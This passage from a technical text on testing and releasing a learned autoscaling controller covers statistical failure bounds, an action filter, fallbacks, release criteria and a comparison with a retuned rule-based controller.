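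Independence between test runs is the harder condition to meet. The 2,880 decisions in a day share the same traffic and software, so they are closer to one run than to 2,880. Replaying one evening 3,000 times with a frozen policy still tests only that evening. Testing on 3,000 separate days of live service would take more than eight years, and a week of canary release without a failure is still consistent with failures on up to 35% of days. Evidence about rare failures therefore has to come mostly from simulation, where GS and colleagues start every run from a fresh random state. The reliability of that evidence depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the live service.

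The count also depends on noticing failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide that gives the same 3/n rule, advises checking how thorough the detection methods were. If the test log records only crashes, 3,000 runs with no recorded failure don't show whether any customers paid twice.

Testing the filter separately reduces the work. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, breaks expected loss into three factors:

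$$\text{expected loss} = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}) \times \text{average severity}.$$

In the ticket service, the controller fails when it proposes a dangerous cut, and harm follows if the filter lets that cut through. Suppose the controller proposes no dangerous cuts in 300 independent simulated days, and the filter stops all 3,000 varied dangerous cuts that a tester feeds it. Then, with at least 90% confidence in both bounds together, the controller proposes a dangerous cut on fewer than about 1% of days, and the filter misses fewer than about 0.1% of dangerous cuts. If each day with a dangerous cut has only one, these bounds imply harm on fewer than one day in 100,000.

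This holds only if the filter works as well on days when the controller fails as it does on other days. The tester should therefore include faults that affect both, such as a false load reading, among the 3,000 cases.

### The release decision

A controller should not be released, however much it saves, if a forbidden command passed the filter, a service did not recover, or the fallback controller failed to take over. If it passes those tests, the operator can weigh its cost against its performance. A ticket seller might pay PPO's extra 24% to avoid four minutes of SLO violations during a popular sale, but the extra cost is probably not justified for an internal reporting tool.

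A release can also give the learner only part of the decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds that companies usually confine learning to a narrow part of an existing controller. At Meta, for example, a learner tunes the parameters of an existing advertising bidder. The ticket service could keep the Kubernetes rule and let a learner adjust only its target, between 60% and 75%. According to the survey, a credible account of a deployment must also document what the learner controlled, how it reached production, which safeguards and fallbacks it had, and how its effect was measured.

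Approval should apply to one version of the system and have an end date. Srivastava proposes recording which components each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. For example, if a new release reduces the load each replica can handle, the tests of the minimum replica count are no longer valid, but the test that the controller cannot delete the database still is. The principle is sensible, but the scheme has not yet been tested empirically. A controller that keeps learning after release changes its own policy, so tests of the old policy gradually lose their value, while tests of a filter that works for any policy remain useful.

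Keeping the rule-based controller is a real option, and the operator should cost it with the rule at its best. The ticket service's rule runs 10 replicas at peak because its target is 60%. At 75% it would run

$$\left\lceil \frac{600}{100 \times 0.75} \right\rceil = 8,$$

which is exactly the floor that the filter would impose on the learned controller. One changed number captures the whole saving at peak, at the same loss of spare capacity. The learned controller then has to earn its place at other times, by anticipating bursts or by coordinating decisions that a single formula can't express.

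The retuned rule is predictable and needs no training data or retraining, and many operators already know how it fails. A learned controller also needs a simulator, a filter, a fallback and people to maintain them. If it doesn't clearly beat the retuned rule on the operator's own traffic by enough to justify these additions, the operator should keep the rule. The operator can still run the learned controller in shadow mode to gather evidence for a later decision without putting users at risk.
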